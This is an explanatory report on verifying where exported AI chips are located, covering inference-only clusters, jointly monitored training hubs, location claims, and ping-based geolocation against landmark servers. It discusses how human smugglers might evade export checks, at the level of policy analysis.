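# Location assurance for AI computing hosted abroad: inference-only clusters and jointly monitored training hubs

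## What are inference-only clusters and jointly monitored training hubs, and why does their location matter?

An inference-only cluster is a group of AI chips whose operator promises to use them to run finished AI models and not to train new ones at scale. A jointly monitored training hub is a site where developers train large models while two or more states can check what they do. Either may be in a country where few of the parties with a stake in the chips are based. Outsiders then have little reason to trust promises about how the chips are used unless they can tell where the chips are, that they stay there and that none have gone missing. Location assurance means reliable evidence on these points, whether from inspectors, the chips themselves or a mix of methods.

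### Chips, models and the two kinds of work

An accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to train and run AI models. Operators install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, which are buildings that house computers and their power supply, cooling and network. Fast links join the chips into pods, which are sets that work as one unit. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the example of an Nvidia machine with 72 accelerators in one rack.

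A model is a program plus a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeating a cycle in which the chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure how far its outputs fall short of what the developers want, calculate a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, and apply the changes. Each chip handles only a share of the work, so the chips must keep exchanging results, which is why *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats fast communication between accelerators as a key requirement for training the best models. Inference uses the weights to answer a question without changing them. The few pages of text that go in and out are a tiny amount of data compared with what chips exchange in training.

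Most AI chips now in use can handle both training and inference, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Some newer chips specialise in inference and would probably be poor at training, but the guide warns that a determined state might train on them anyway. "Inference-only" is therefore a promise about how a cluster will be used, and somebody has to check it, for instance by capping the data that may pass between pods.

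### Six parties who may all be different

In a hypothetical case, an American company sells 10,000 accelerators to an investment firm in Singapore. The firm places them in about 139 racks, 72 to a rack, in a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. A Malaysian company runs the machines and rents them out for inference only. At a second hypothetical site, in a neutral country, two rival powers train large models and monitor each other.

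| Party | Johor cluster | Neutral training hub |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | American chipmaker | Chipmakers that both rivals accept |
| Owner | Singaporean investment firm | Each rival's companies, for their own share |
| Operator | Malaysian data-centre company | An institution that neither rival controls alone |
| Host | Malaysia | The neutral state |
| Remote user | Firms anywhere that rent the computing power | Each rival's model developers |
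| Verifier | The US export authority, or an inspector it trusts | Each rival, checking the other |

Two roles, prover and verifier, apply across this list. The prover has to show that it keeps a promise, and the verifier checks the evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes these terms from computer security and allows the prover to be a company or a government, since a government can bind the firms on its territory. In Johor the operator is the prover, perhaps with Malaysia's backing. At the hub, each rival is both prover and verifier.

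The remote user is the easiest party to overlook. A firm can rent the Johor machines from another country, so every chip can be where its owner said it would be and still serve someone the supplier's government meant to exclude. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief, lists renting in another jurisdiction as a way around checks that depend on where hardware is or where it was shipped. The US government shares this concern. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story.

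### Who promises what, and what each side gains

In Johor, the operator promises the American authority that it will run finished models and will not train new ones at scale. The owner promises to leave the accelerators where they are. Malaysia, if it joins the agreement, promises to allow inspections. In return, the chipmaker gets a sale, the owner and operator get rental income, Malaysia gets domestic computing capacity, and the American government gets some confidence that it has not equipped a competitor's next training run. Baker and colleagues suggest that if verifiers could check how buyers use exported chips, suppliers might earn more than they do under bans on whole countries, and governments could still meet the bans' security aims.

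Each rival at the hub promises the other that its training there will follow shared rules, such as a limit on the size of a run or a set of safety tests, and accepts the other's monitoring in exchange for being able to monitor the other. The host promises to give both rivals access without favouring either. Harack and colleagues describe the neutral, mutually verified data centre this would need, where both sides have checked the hardware and software and a third state or an international body is in control. They think of it mainly as a small facility for running compliance checks. Their more ambitious version would host large-scale training, and one advantage is that a rival that withdraws from the agreement risks leaving its chips behind.

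Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources toward a common goal. They consider rules about what data centres compute unverifiable today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. A jointly monitored hub would need both a pooling agreement and such rules, so how soon it could be fully verified depends on the rules.

Monitoring a hub also verifies only the computing done there. Two rivals could follow the rules in the neutral country and train something forbidden at home. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into confirming that the uses a party declares are as it describes them, and establishing that no large undeclared uses exist, either inside known data centres or in hidden ones. This verification should also cover the Johor cluster, because its 10,000 accelerators exceed the "thousands" at which Baker and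 colleagues start to count computing as large-scale.

### Three reasons why location matters

Location largely determines whose laws apply to the chips and whose inspectors can get to them. Malaysian officials can enter a building in Johor with a court order, whereas American officials can enter it only if Malaysia agrees. Harack and colleagues point out that even if a host lets foreigners guard a site, as it does with embassies, it can still limit which people and equipment get in, monitor the signals that come out and, as a last resort, seize the site by force. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verification gets easier when the world's accelerators are in fewer countries and fewer buildings, and that for this purpose it matters mainly where the chips are, and much less who owns or uses them. That seems right about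 inspection but less convincing about control, since a remote user can be beyond the host's reach and a supplier's government can impose export conditions from abroad.

The second reason location matters is that it connects evidence sent over a network with physical inspection. Some accelerators can produce an attestation, a message signed with a key stored inside the chip that proves its identity and sometimes the state of its software. The message cannot show whether somebody has opened the server or run an extra cable to the next pod. An inspector can see those things, but only after learning which building to visit. Once the inspector has matched a chip in Johor to its signature and found its surroundings in order, later messages from that chip are stronger evidence, provided it has not moved. Location does not replace either kind of evidence, and Baker and colleagues stress that finding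 a data centre is very different from knowing what it does.

Location matters for now because nobody fully trusts the chips. Better hardware could plausibly let verifiers manage without knowing locations at all. Harack and colleagues sketch a data centre in a shipping container, which both sides would inspect once. Its owner could then move it to a secret place, while sensors and signed messages kept showing that nobody had tampered with the inside. Military users, who have good reason to hide their hardware, might accept nothing else. Scher and Thiergart expect that strong controls inside chips could one day make location unnecessary. Both ideas depend on hardware that can keep its keys safe from a state with physical access to the chip, and Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that existing chips probably could not. Harack and colleagues call the container scheme highly speculative.

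Finally, a recorded location makes it possible to detect when chips are removed. Missing accelerators are hard to find again, because Scher and Thiergart note that no physical property distinguishes them from other computers at a distance. They also doubt that a verification scheme could rely much on searching for secret data centres, except perhaps those with more than 50,000 accelerators. The whole Johor cluster is a fifth of that size. If half of it disappeared, the missing 5,000 chips would match the batch that Scher and Thiergart use to illustrate a different danger, in which several modest clusters train one large model together over long distances. So the useful time to raise an alarm is when the chips leave. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure location check would help, because an early sign of something odd lets the American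 export-control agency investigate sooner and raises a smuggler's risk of getting caught.

### From self-governing chips to layers of evidence

Research on this subject is new, and Baker and colleagues count only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 that deal explicitly with verifying rules on the most advanced AI. Much of the early work proposed using the chips themselves for verification. One example is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Export-control officials had no reliable way to learn where the chips they regulated had ended up, so the paper proposed that chips help prove their own location. It favoured delay-based verification, which uses the time a chip's signed reply takes to limit how far away the chip can be.

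The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) made a bolder proposal, called a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". A secure processor beside each accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant casing, would enforce whatever rules several governments had jointly approved, including limits on the size of training runs. In principle, location would hardly matter, because the processor would enforce the rules wherever the chip was.

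In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed locating AI accelerators first, then ruling out facilities without enough computing power for large training runs, and finally checking what the remaining facilities are doing. To locate the accelerators, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras using existing technology, if governments let them in. Chips that securely report their own locations would make these visits unnecessary, but Scher and Thiergart estimated that this option was at least two years away.

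Two reports followed in July 2025. Harack and colleagues made worst-case assumptions, including that developers would learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and still concluded that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they worked at it. Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of checks, from security features in chips to whistleblowers and national intelligence, so that the others could still work if one failed. They acknowledged that a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until engineers had done much more work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board had found even less agreement a month earlier. Its experts' estimates for hardware that rival states could use to check each other ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

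*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty published that November, would let an international body limit the speed of the links between chips so that permitted inference would look different from forbidden training.

### The position in December 2026

Accelerators already run abroad under deals that set conditions on their location. But rival states do not appear to operate a jointly monitored training hub anywhere, and no public announcement of one was known as of early December 2026.

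The nearest thing to a jointly monitored training hub is a dialogue between the United States and China. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what either side would have to tell the other. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that involves AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary. They differed on regulation, with Donald Trump warning that it could hamper innovation and Xi Jinping asking that AI stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). None of these reports mentions inspectors, shared hardware or access to a data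 centre.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that effective cooperation means agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

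At the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke, participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries would share. The pools were meant to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, not to let rivals check on each other, but they would raise some of the same questions about who hosts, operates and may inspect the hardware. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) reported on 24 November in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements both the US and Chinese governments could accept still need research and testing.

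## What would a location claim have to prove?

A location claim states that identified chips are at a stated place at a stated time. For the hypothetical Johor cluster, it might read, "The 10,000 accelerators sold to the Singaporean firm are in this data centre today." An American official who wants to rely on that claim has to be sure of identity, position, time, continuity, completeness and control, any of which can fail while the other five hold.

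### Six parts of the claim

Identity means that the evidence comes from these chips and no others. A chip can prove its identity remotely by attestation, which it signs with a private key. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem for remote location checks. If a smuggler extracts the key, the chip can go abroad while an ordinary computer in Johor signs in its place, and the verifier will locate the computer instead of the chip. Some chips cannot sign at all. Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, relies on signed reports that only the company's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). For older chips, someone may have to read the serial numbers in person.

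How exact the position must be depends on the promise. Proving that chips are outside a forbidden country is often far easier than proving that they are in a particular building. Checks that time a chip's replies are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported by Voltgrid News. A circle of that size around a building near the Johor strait takes in much of Singapore, so the check could not establish which country's law applies. But it would easily show that the chips are not in mainland China, which is more than 1,000 miles away.

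A location claim also needs a date and fresh evidence. Otherwise the operator could record a chip's reply in March and replay it in June, after the chip has gone. Verifiers can prevent this by sending a new random number with each check and requiring the chip to sign it.

Even if two checks a month apart are both reliable, chips could leave, do other work and come back between them. A location claim therefore also needs evidence of continuity, meaning that the chips stayed in place between checks. This could come from the cameras or self-reporting chips that Scher and Thiergart propose. Proof of delivery is a poor substitute because chips can be shipped onward after they arrive. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, includes onward shipment through Southeast Asia among the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

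Completeness means that the list of chips has no gaps. All 10,000 listed accelerators could answer correctly from Johor while another 2,000, which the firm bought through a reseller and never listed, train a model somewhere else. Harack and colleagues count proving a negative among the basic challenges of verification, and estimates of chip smuggling show the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, which shows that nobody has a complete list. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all China's computing power.

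Control concerns who can command the chips. The engineers in Johor, a parent company abroad, or a tenant who has rented the machines for a year may hold the passwords. Control can change hands while the chips stay where they are, so measuring their position can't detect the change. Control is not strictly a fact about location, but it belongs in the analysis because people who ask where chips are usually also want to know who can use them, and may be tempted to infer this from the chips' location.

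### CSET's four criteria

CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* set a standard for methods of locating exported chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. A verifiable method gives the regulator evidence it can check for itself, and an accurate one places the chip close to its real location. A secure method works even when the chip's owner tries to cheat, and a repeatable one can be run again and again.

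The CSET team applied the criteria to physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and geolocation. The geolocation methods they considered were satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based verification (the delay-based method). Only physical inspections and ping-based verification passed. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

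These four criteria fit some of the six parts much better than others. Accuracy covers position. Security covers identity, since the obvious way to cheat is to have something else answer for the chip. Repeatability produces a series of dated positions, which covers time and partly covers continuity, though it doesn't show where the chip was between checks. Verifiability applies to the evidence for any part. None of the criteria requires a complete list of chips or addresses control.

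That choice is reasonable for CSET's purpose. Feldgoise described the aim as giving export officials leads and making smuggling more expensive. A chip that turns up in the wrong place or stops responding is a useful lead, even if officials don't know how many others are missing. But pinging yields no leads on chips that were never on the list.

The usefulness of CSET's cost comparison also depends on the purpose of the checks. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. It concluded that the best system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of inspections. Chips found per dollar is a sensible measure for an agency that watches thousands of buyers on a limited budget. A government watching one rival at a training hub is more worried about missing a single cluster,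 and might pay for inspections that are poor value by CSET's measure.

### From "the chips are in Malaysia" to "the promise is kept"

Suppose the American authority has a sound location claim for the Johor cluster. The operator has promised to run inference only, and only for permitted customers. To conclude from the chips' location that the operator is keeping its promise, the authority would have to reason as follows:

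1. The listed chips are in Malaysia and have been there since the last check.
2. The list includes every chip that the promise covers.
3. Only permitted customers can give the chips work.
4. Those customers, and the operator itself, use the chips for inference only.
5. If any of this stopped being true, Malaysian law would allow officials to find out and act, and they would do so.

Therefore the operator is keeping its promise, and the authority can expect it to go on doing so.

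Evidence of identity, position, time and continuity supports the premise that the listed chips are in Malaysia, but it does not directly support the premises about customers and use. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise separates three kinds of checks. End-location checks show that chips remain in authorised places, end-user checks show that those who buy or rent computing power are legitimate, and end-use checks show that nobody is using that computing power for a prohibited purpose.

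Location can help answer questions about customers and use, but only through the host country. Because the chips are in Malaysia, Malaysian officials may be able to demand the operator's customer records, inspect its network and switch the machines off. Whether they can do so depends on Malaysian law, and whether they do depends on their willingness to use it. If the law gave inspectors no right to see what customers run, the authority could know the position of every chip to the metre and still learn nothing about training. Malaysia may also be unable to act against a remote customer. The American authority could set conditions of sale, such as a right to stop further deliveries, but that power comes from the supply of chips and would exist wherever they were.

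Uncertainty also accumulates across the five premises. If the authority is 90% sure of each one, given those before it, it should be only 59% sure that all five are true. Better tracking that raises confidence in the premise about place to 99% raises the total to only 65%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how little the authority may gain by spending its whole verification budget on tracking location.

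### The objection that location means little without the user

Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, made a blunter case against the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location verification for advanced chips. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that a chip's location means something only in context. An accelerator in a Singapore server could be running regional cloud services for an American company, or it could be part of a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. Hoefer expects cheats to send location signals through proxy networks or switch them off, and would instead put the effort into vetting customers, overseeing resellers and monitoring cloud services.

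Supporters of the bill largely accept the point about context. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the bill, says location software would only confirm a chip's approximate region and would not let anyone see which models the chip is training or what data it processes. The non-profit says this to reassure people about privacy, but it also means that location evidence doesn't show what a chip is being used for. The case for location checks then rests on the claim that they are one necessary input among several, and on the argument from AI Frontiers that even an imperfect check gives early warning.

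Hoefer's Singapore example shows that location is not sufficient, but it is still useful because the measures Hoefer prefers depend on it. An official can monitor a cloud provider only if the chips are still in that provider's data centre, and even careful vetting of a buyer achieves little once the buyer has shipped the chips to somebody else. The warning about proxies is more serious, though how much it matters depends on the method. A stolen key is a harder problem than a proxy, because a detour through a proxy delays a timed reply and so makes the chip look farther away, not nearer.

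Policy now addresses both where chips are and who may use them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported Nvidia's announcement on 30 November 2026 that companies outside the United States that rent out accelerators ("neoclouds") must use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their chips are. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the same announcement included a plan to apply new American rules on remote access worldwide. Those rules cover who may use the chips, which the tracking tool does not address.

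### A sealed data centre in a secret place

If location is necessary for verification, it should be impossible to verify a promise about how AI computing is used without knowing where the hardware is. A good test of this is the sealed shipping container that Harack and colleagues propose, which both sides would inspect before its owner hid it. The proposal has to meet strict demands, because they assume that future treaties might have to cover even the AI that armies and intelligence agencies use for secret work.

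The word "location" usually covers both absolute location and relative location. Absolute location is a chip's place on the map, while relative location is its place inside an enclosure that the verifier has examined, such as a container, a room or a single rack. The container scheme relies only on relative location. The verifier does not know which continent the chips are on but must be certain that they are still inside the box and connected as they were on the day of the inspection.

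Relative location matters in ordinary data centres as well. Scher and Thiergart describe a cap on the data that may pass in and out of a group of 128 chips. An operator could get around the cap by running a new cable to the next group, a few metres across the hall. A location check with an error of 20 metres could not detect that, let alone one with an error of 20 miles. For an inference-only cluster, the chips' position inside the building is therefore often the location that matters most to the promise.

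The container makes some of the six parts of a location claim harder to prove. Identity and time work as before. Continuity matters much more, because the verifier cannot go back and inspect after a gap in the record unless the owner agrees to bring the container to a meeting place. Completeness now requires showing both that all the inspected chips are still in the container and that the owner has no others outside it. The seal can help only with the first. Control has to come from rules built into the container, since no host can send in officials.

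Even the signed messages would reveal part of the secret if they came straight from the container, since their timing would limit how far away it could be. The owner could hide this by delaying every message, because delay only makes the possible area larger.

Without knowing the container's location, the verifier permanently loses the ability to send someone to the site. If the messages stop, the verifier may be unable to tell whether the cause is a power cut or people cutting the container open. An agreement would have to specify in advance what happens then, perhaps by setting a deadline for presenting the container and a penalty for missing it. So absolute location is not strictly necessary for checking a promise about how the accelerators are used, but it is necessary for checking a promise about where they are. The Johor owner promised to leave the accelerators in Malaysia, so a sealed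 container at an unknown address would not satisfy the verifier.

### Chips that carry their own rules

With a tamper-resistant chip, the enclosure need only be as large as the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses guarantees of this kind, in which a "guarantee processor" would in principle enforce agreed rules wherever the chip was.

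Aarne and Petrie nevertheless want an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, as well as tracking before and after production. Without these, an attacker could divert protected chips to a secret site and work undisturbed on breaking the protection, or stockpile ordinary chips instead. How much this matters depends on the rule being broken. They estimate that breaking rules on the development of new models would take a large number of compromised chips. A few would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, or on deployment, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

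Rivals would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each build a security processor, and each device would lock itself if the two processors' outputs differed. Each bloc could also supply one of several nested protective casings. During production, inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000. At that rate, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000. The chance falls to less than 10% for a batch of 100 and 0.1% for a single device. Sampling is therefore a decent defence against a secret training cluster but does little to prevent the theft of one model. This is one reason Aarne and Petrie add other layers, such as cameras in the factories and the random assignment of chips to customers.

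A later survey, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), gives little reason to drop those layers. It examined attacks from chip design through manufacturing and found that no single technique protects well enough. While that remains true, knowing a chip's location is a useful second line of defence, because tampering with a chip normally requires physical access.

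Tamper-resistant chips could plausibly replace proof of location in one case, where the aim is only to stop a particular owner from misusing particular chips, as in Johor. Aarne and Petrie point out that stocks of unprotected chips matter only if the aim is a rule for everyone, so in this case the owner's other hardware doesn't matter. A rule that limits training worldwide still needs completeness, which means tracking chips from the factory, however good the guarantee processor is.

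### What each arrangement needs

Scher and Thiergart would test compliance with a training limit by asking whether enough unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The same question gives rough requirements for location. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 10 million chip-hours and the verifier will accept losing track of 1 million in a year. A chip that runs all year supplies 8,760 hours, so about 114 missing chips would use up the allowance. That is roughly 1% of the Johor cluster, but only 0.1% of a hub with 100,000 chips. If all the chips went missing just after a check, the Johor cluster would use up the allowance in 100 hours, or about four days, and the hub in 10 hours.

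These figures probably require more frequent checks than necessary, since dismantling, moving and restarting 139 racks would take longer than an afternoon. They may also allow too many missing chips, because the allowance has to cover every site that could contribute to the same run. That allowance shrinks as developers learn to do more with less computing power, which Harack and colleagues assume could happen quickly. The entries below are illustrations based on these assumptions, not an agreed standard.

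| Arrangement | Precision | Frequency of checks | Tolerable share of missing chips | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export sale on condition that chips stay out of a banned country | Hundreds of miles, or much finer near its border | About monthly | A few per cent, if the aim is to find leads | Who bought the chips and who rents them |
| Inference-only cluster of 10,000 chips | The building, and each chip's pod inside it | At least every four days, with seals or cameras in between | About 1% | Data passing between pods, customer records, the host's right to inspect |
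| Jointly monitored hub of 100,000 chips | The building, and each chip's rack inside it | Continuous | About 0.1% | What the chips compute, who can command them, whether either rival trains elsewhere |
| Sealed movable data centre | None on the map, exact inside the container | Continuous | None from inside the container | Inspection before sealing, a procedure for lost contact, a count of chips outside |
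| Tamper-resistant chips, anywhere | None in principle, the region as a second line of defence | Regular signed reports | Up to about 100 for limits on large training runs, close to none for preventing model theft | Oversight of factories, independent testing, a registry of ordinary chips |

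## How can signal timing show where a chip is?

Of the two methods that met CSET's criteria, only delay-based verification can be done without visiting the data centre. It works because no signal travels faster than light. If a computer at a known place sends a message to a chip and gets an answer three thousandths of a second later, the chip must be within a few hundred kilometres of that computer, whatever its owner claims. The computer that does the timing is called a landmark server, or landmark.

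Using signal timing to check location predates the concern about AI chips. In 2015, Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot proposed it in *CPV* for gambling, voting and streaming sites, whose users may have good reason to lie about where they are.

### One check, step by step

Suppose the American authority wants to check one chip in the hypothetical Johor cluster, and uses a landmark in Singapore.

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
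2. The chip signs the number with the private key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The time between sending and receiving, known as the round-trip time or RTT, gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Landmarks in other places do the same, and the chip must lie within all of their limits at once.
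6. The verifier repeats the whole check later to see whether the chip has moved.

Besides preventing replays, the random number stops the operator from answering early. If the operator could predict the number, a distant machine could send its answer before the question reached it and so appear closer than it was.

In an IAPS outline of such a system, each landmark sends about 20 pings in a row and keeps only the fastest reply. Congestion and detours can only add delay, so the fastest reply has the least of it and gives the tightest limit on how far away the chip can be.

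Most accelerators cannot run this exchange alone. The server's ordinary processor relays the messages, and the scheme fails if that processor can copy the chip's key and respond without the chip. The operator must also open its firewall to the landmarks. A chip cannot respond until it is installed, so the method cannot detect diversion between export and installation, as IAPS points out in its 2026 report.

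### From time to distance

The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so it covers the distance twice. This gives the limit

d ≤ v × RTT / 2

where d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, and v is the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). Radio waves or a laser beam in free space cover about 300 km.

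If the chip in Johor replies to the Singapore landmark in 3 ms and the signal travelled by fibre, the chip is at most 200 × 3 / 2 = 300 km from the landmark. If the verifier cannot rule out a radio or satellite link, the limit is 450 km.

Either figure rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. A signal would need at least 20 ms for the round trip by fibre, or just over 13 ms through free space. But neither circle is small enough to show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. The smaller one covers all of Johor, many Indonesian islands and part of Sumatra, and the larger one reaches past Kuala Lumpur.

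| Fastest reply to the Singapore landmark | Limit by fibre | Limit through free space | What the reply shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | 45 km | Not in China; could be in Singapore, Johor or the nearest Indonesian islands |
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | Not in China; could be in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | Not in mainland China; could be in much of South-East Asia |
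| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Could be in southern China |

Even a reply in 0.3 ms would not show which of the three countries the chip is in, because Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam are both so close to the landmark. The verifier would need a landmark somewhere else. If a landmark next to the Johor data centre got a reply in 0.2 ms, the chip would be within 20 km of it by fibre, or within 30 km through free space. That would rule out Singapore if the data centre was more than 30 km from the border.

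Times this short leave almost no room for the chip's own work. Every millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to the fibre limit. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an operator who found a faster way to sign could then use the time saved to move the chip farther away. Voltgrid News attributes to CSET a best accuracy of about 20 miles, which would correspond to a total delay of about a third of a millisecond by fibre.

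A fast reply shows that a chip is near, but a slow one shows very little, because an operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light could have made the journey. A chip that takes 25 ms to answer a signal from Singapore might be in China, or it might be in Johor behind a poor connection. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, conclude that enforcement needs honest landmarks near the chips, since without them an operator can widen the possible area at will or stop responding.

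A change in timing can still be a useful clue. If a chip that has answered in 3 ms for months starts taking 25 ms, somebody may have moved it. IAPS's 2024 paper suggests looking for such changes but cautions that a new network route could have the same effect.

### How much several landmarks help

Alpay and Alpay tried the method on accelerators rented from cloud providers. For a machine in Sofia, they got usable times from 30 reference points, but even the tightest limit was a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. They then checked 11 false locations against these measurements and could rule out nine, including New York and Singapore, but not Reykjavik.

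Closer landmarks gave much better results. A test on a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement devices, as landmarks. The nearest probe received a reply in 0.79 ms, so the chip could be at most 79 km away by fibre. Together, the measurements put the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and excluded all 11 false locations. For an older V100 chip, the tightest limit was 298 km, almost the same as in the Johor example, and the final result was accurate only to within 270 km.

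These figures are encouraging evidence of accuracy but weaker evidence that the method can detect cheating. They assume the signal travelled through fibre, and the 79 km limit grows to about 119 km if it could have travelled through free space. The RIPE Atlas probes also timed a network port on the server rather than a signed reply from the chip, so they located whichever machine answered. Alpay and Alpay describe the guarantee as one for cooperative hosts.

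One of the 169 probes reported a reply sooner than light could have made the trip from the probe's registered position. Alpay and Alpay attribute this to a wrong entry in the register, and they excluded the probe by keeping the largest set of mutually consistent measurements. A landmark whose operator deliberately reported false times could do more damage, because a falsely short time makes a distant chip look near. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng and colleagues, describes a method that tolerates some landmarks that report false times by using the geometric constraints that real distances must satisfy. The method would presumably not help if a cheat controlled most of the landmarks.

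Abdou and colleagues devised a location check in which delaying replies counts against the user. They place three landmarks in a triangle around the location the user claims. Lines from a point inside the triangle to its corners divide it into three smaller triangles, whose areas add up to the area of the large one. If the point is outside, the three areas add up to more. The check uses signal delays in place of the lengths of these lines, so a user who holds back replies makes the small triangles bigger and the claim fails.

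In tests with machines in the United States and Canada, this method rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97%) when the user was more than 200 km from the claimed location. The smallest region it could verify was about the size of a circle with a 400 km radius. That is almost four times the area of peninsular Malaysia, so the method in this form could not show that the Johor chips are on the Malaysian side of the border.

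### A physical limit and a calibrated estimate

The formula gives a maximum distance that holds however good the operator's network is. Most systems for locating computers on the internet instead estimate distance from how fast messages normally travel. Cables rarely follow a straight line and routers add delay, so messages usually cover less distance than the formula allows. Abdou and colleagues cite an average of four-ninths of the speed of light, or about 133 km per millisecond. At that speed, the estimated distance for the 3 ms reply from Johor is 200 km, compared with the formula's maximum of 300 km.

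Landmarks can calibrate such estimates by pinging one another, because the distances between them are known. *GeoFINDR* (2025) describes an early scheme that fits a straight line to these measurements. The IAPS outline favors the approach of *BFT-PoLoc*, which draws a curve so that about 95% of the known distances fall below it. The curve gives a maximum distance for each delay, although about 5% of the landmark pairs were farther apart than that maximum.

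Location estimates can be accurate when nobody is cheating. Researchers have reportedly located machines in Europe with a median error under 100 km using 80 landmarks, and achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. But half of all errors exceed the median, and a chip may have an unusually fast connection that makes it seem closer than it is. In a 2024 paper, IAPS warns about dark fibre, private lines that avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. On a very direct line, a chip 290 km from Singapore could just respond within 3 ms. The estimate of 200 km would then be wrong, but the fibre limit of 300 km would still be correct.

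An estimate is probably enough for an agency looking for leads, especially if the agency follows the outline's advice to wait for suspicious readings to persist over hours or days. A verifier who needs to prove that a chip cannot be in a forbidden country should use the physical limit, with the free-space speed if the operator could afford a fast radio link.

### Why satellites and internet addresses are weaker

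Satellite positioning can be accurate to about 3 metres, but the device works out its own position and then reports it, so the verifier has to trust both the signals it receives and the report it sends. Faking GPS signals can cost as little as $200, according to IAPS's 2024 paper. The signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, so the owner would have to install an antenna.

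Europe's Galileo satellites can authenticate their signals, and the IAPS outline suggests using them at sites near a border, where timing is too coarse to tell which side a chip is on. Authentication would make a signal harder to fake, but it would not show where the chip is, because the owner could put the antenna in Johor and relay the signal to a chip elsewhere.

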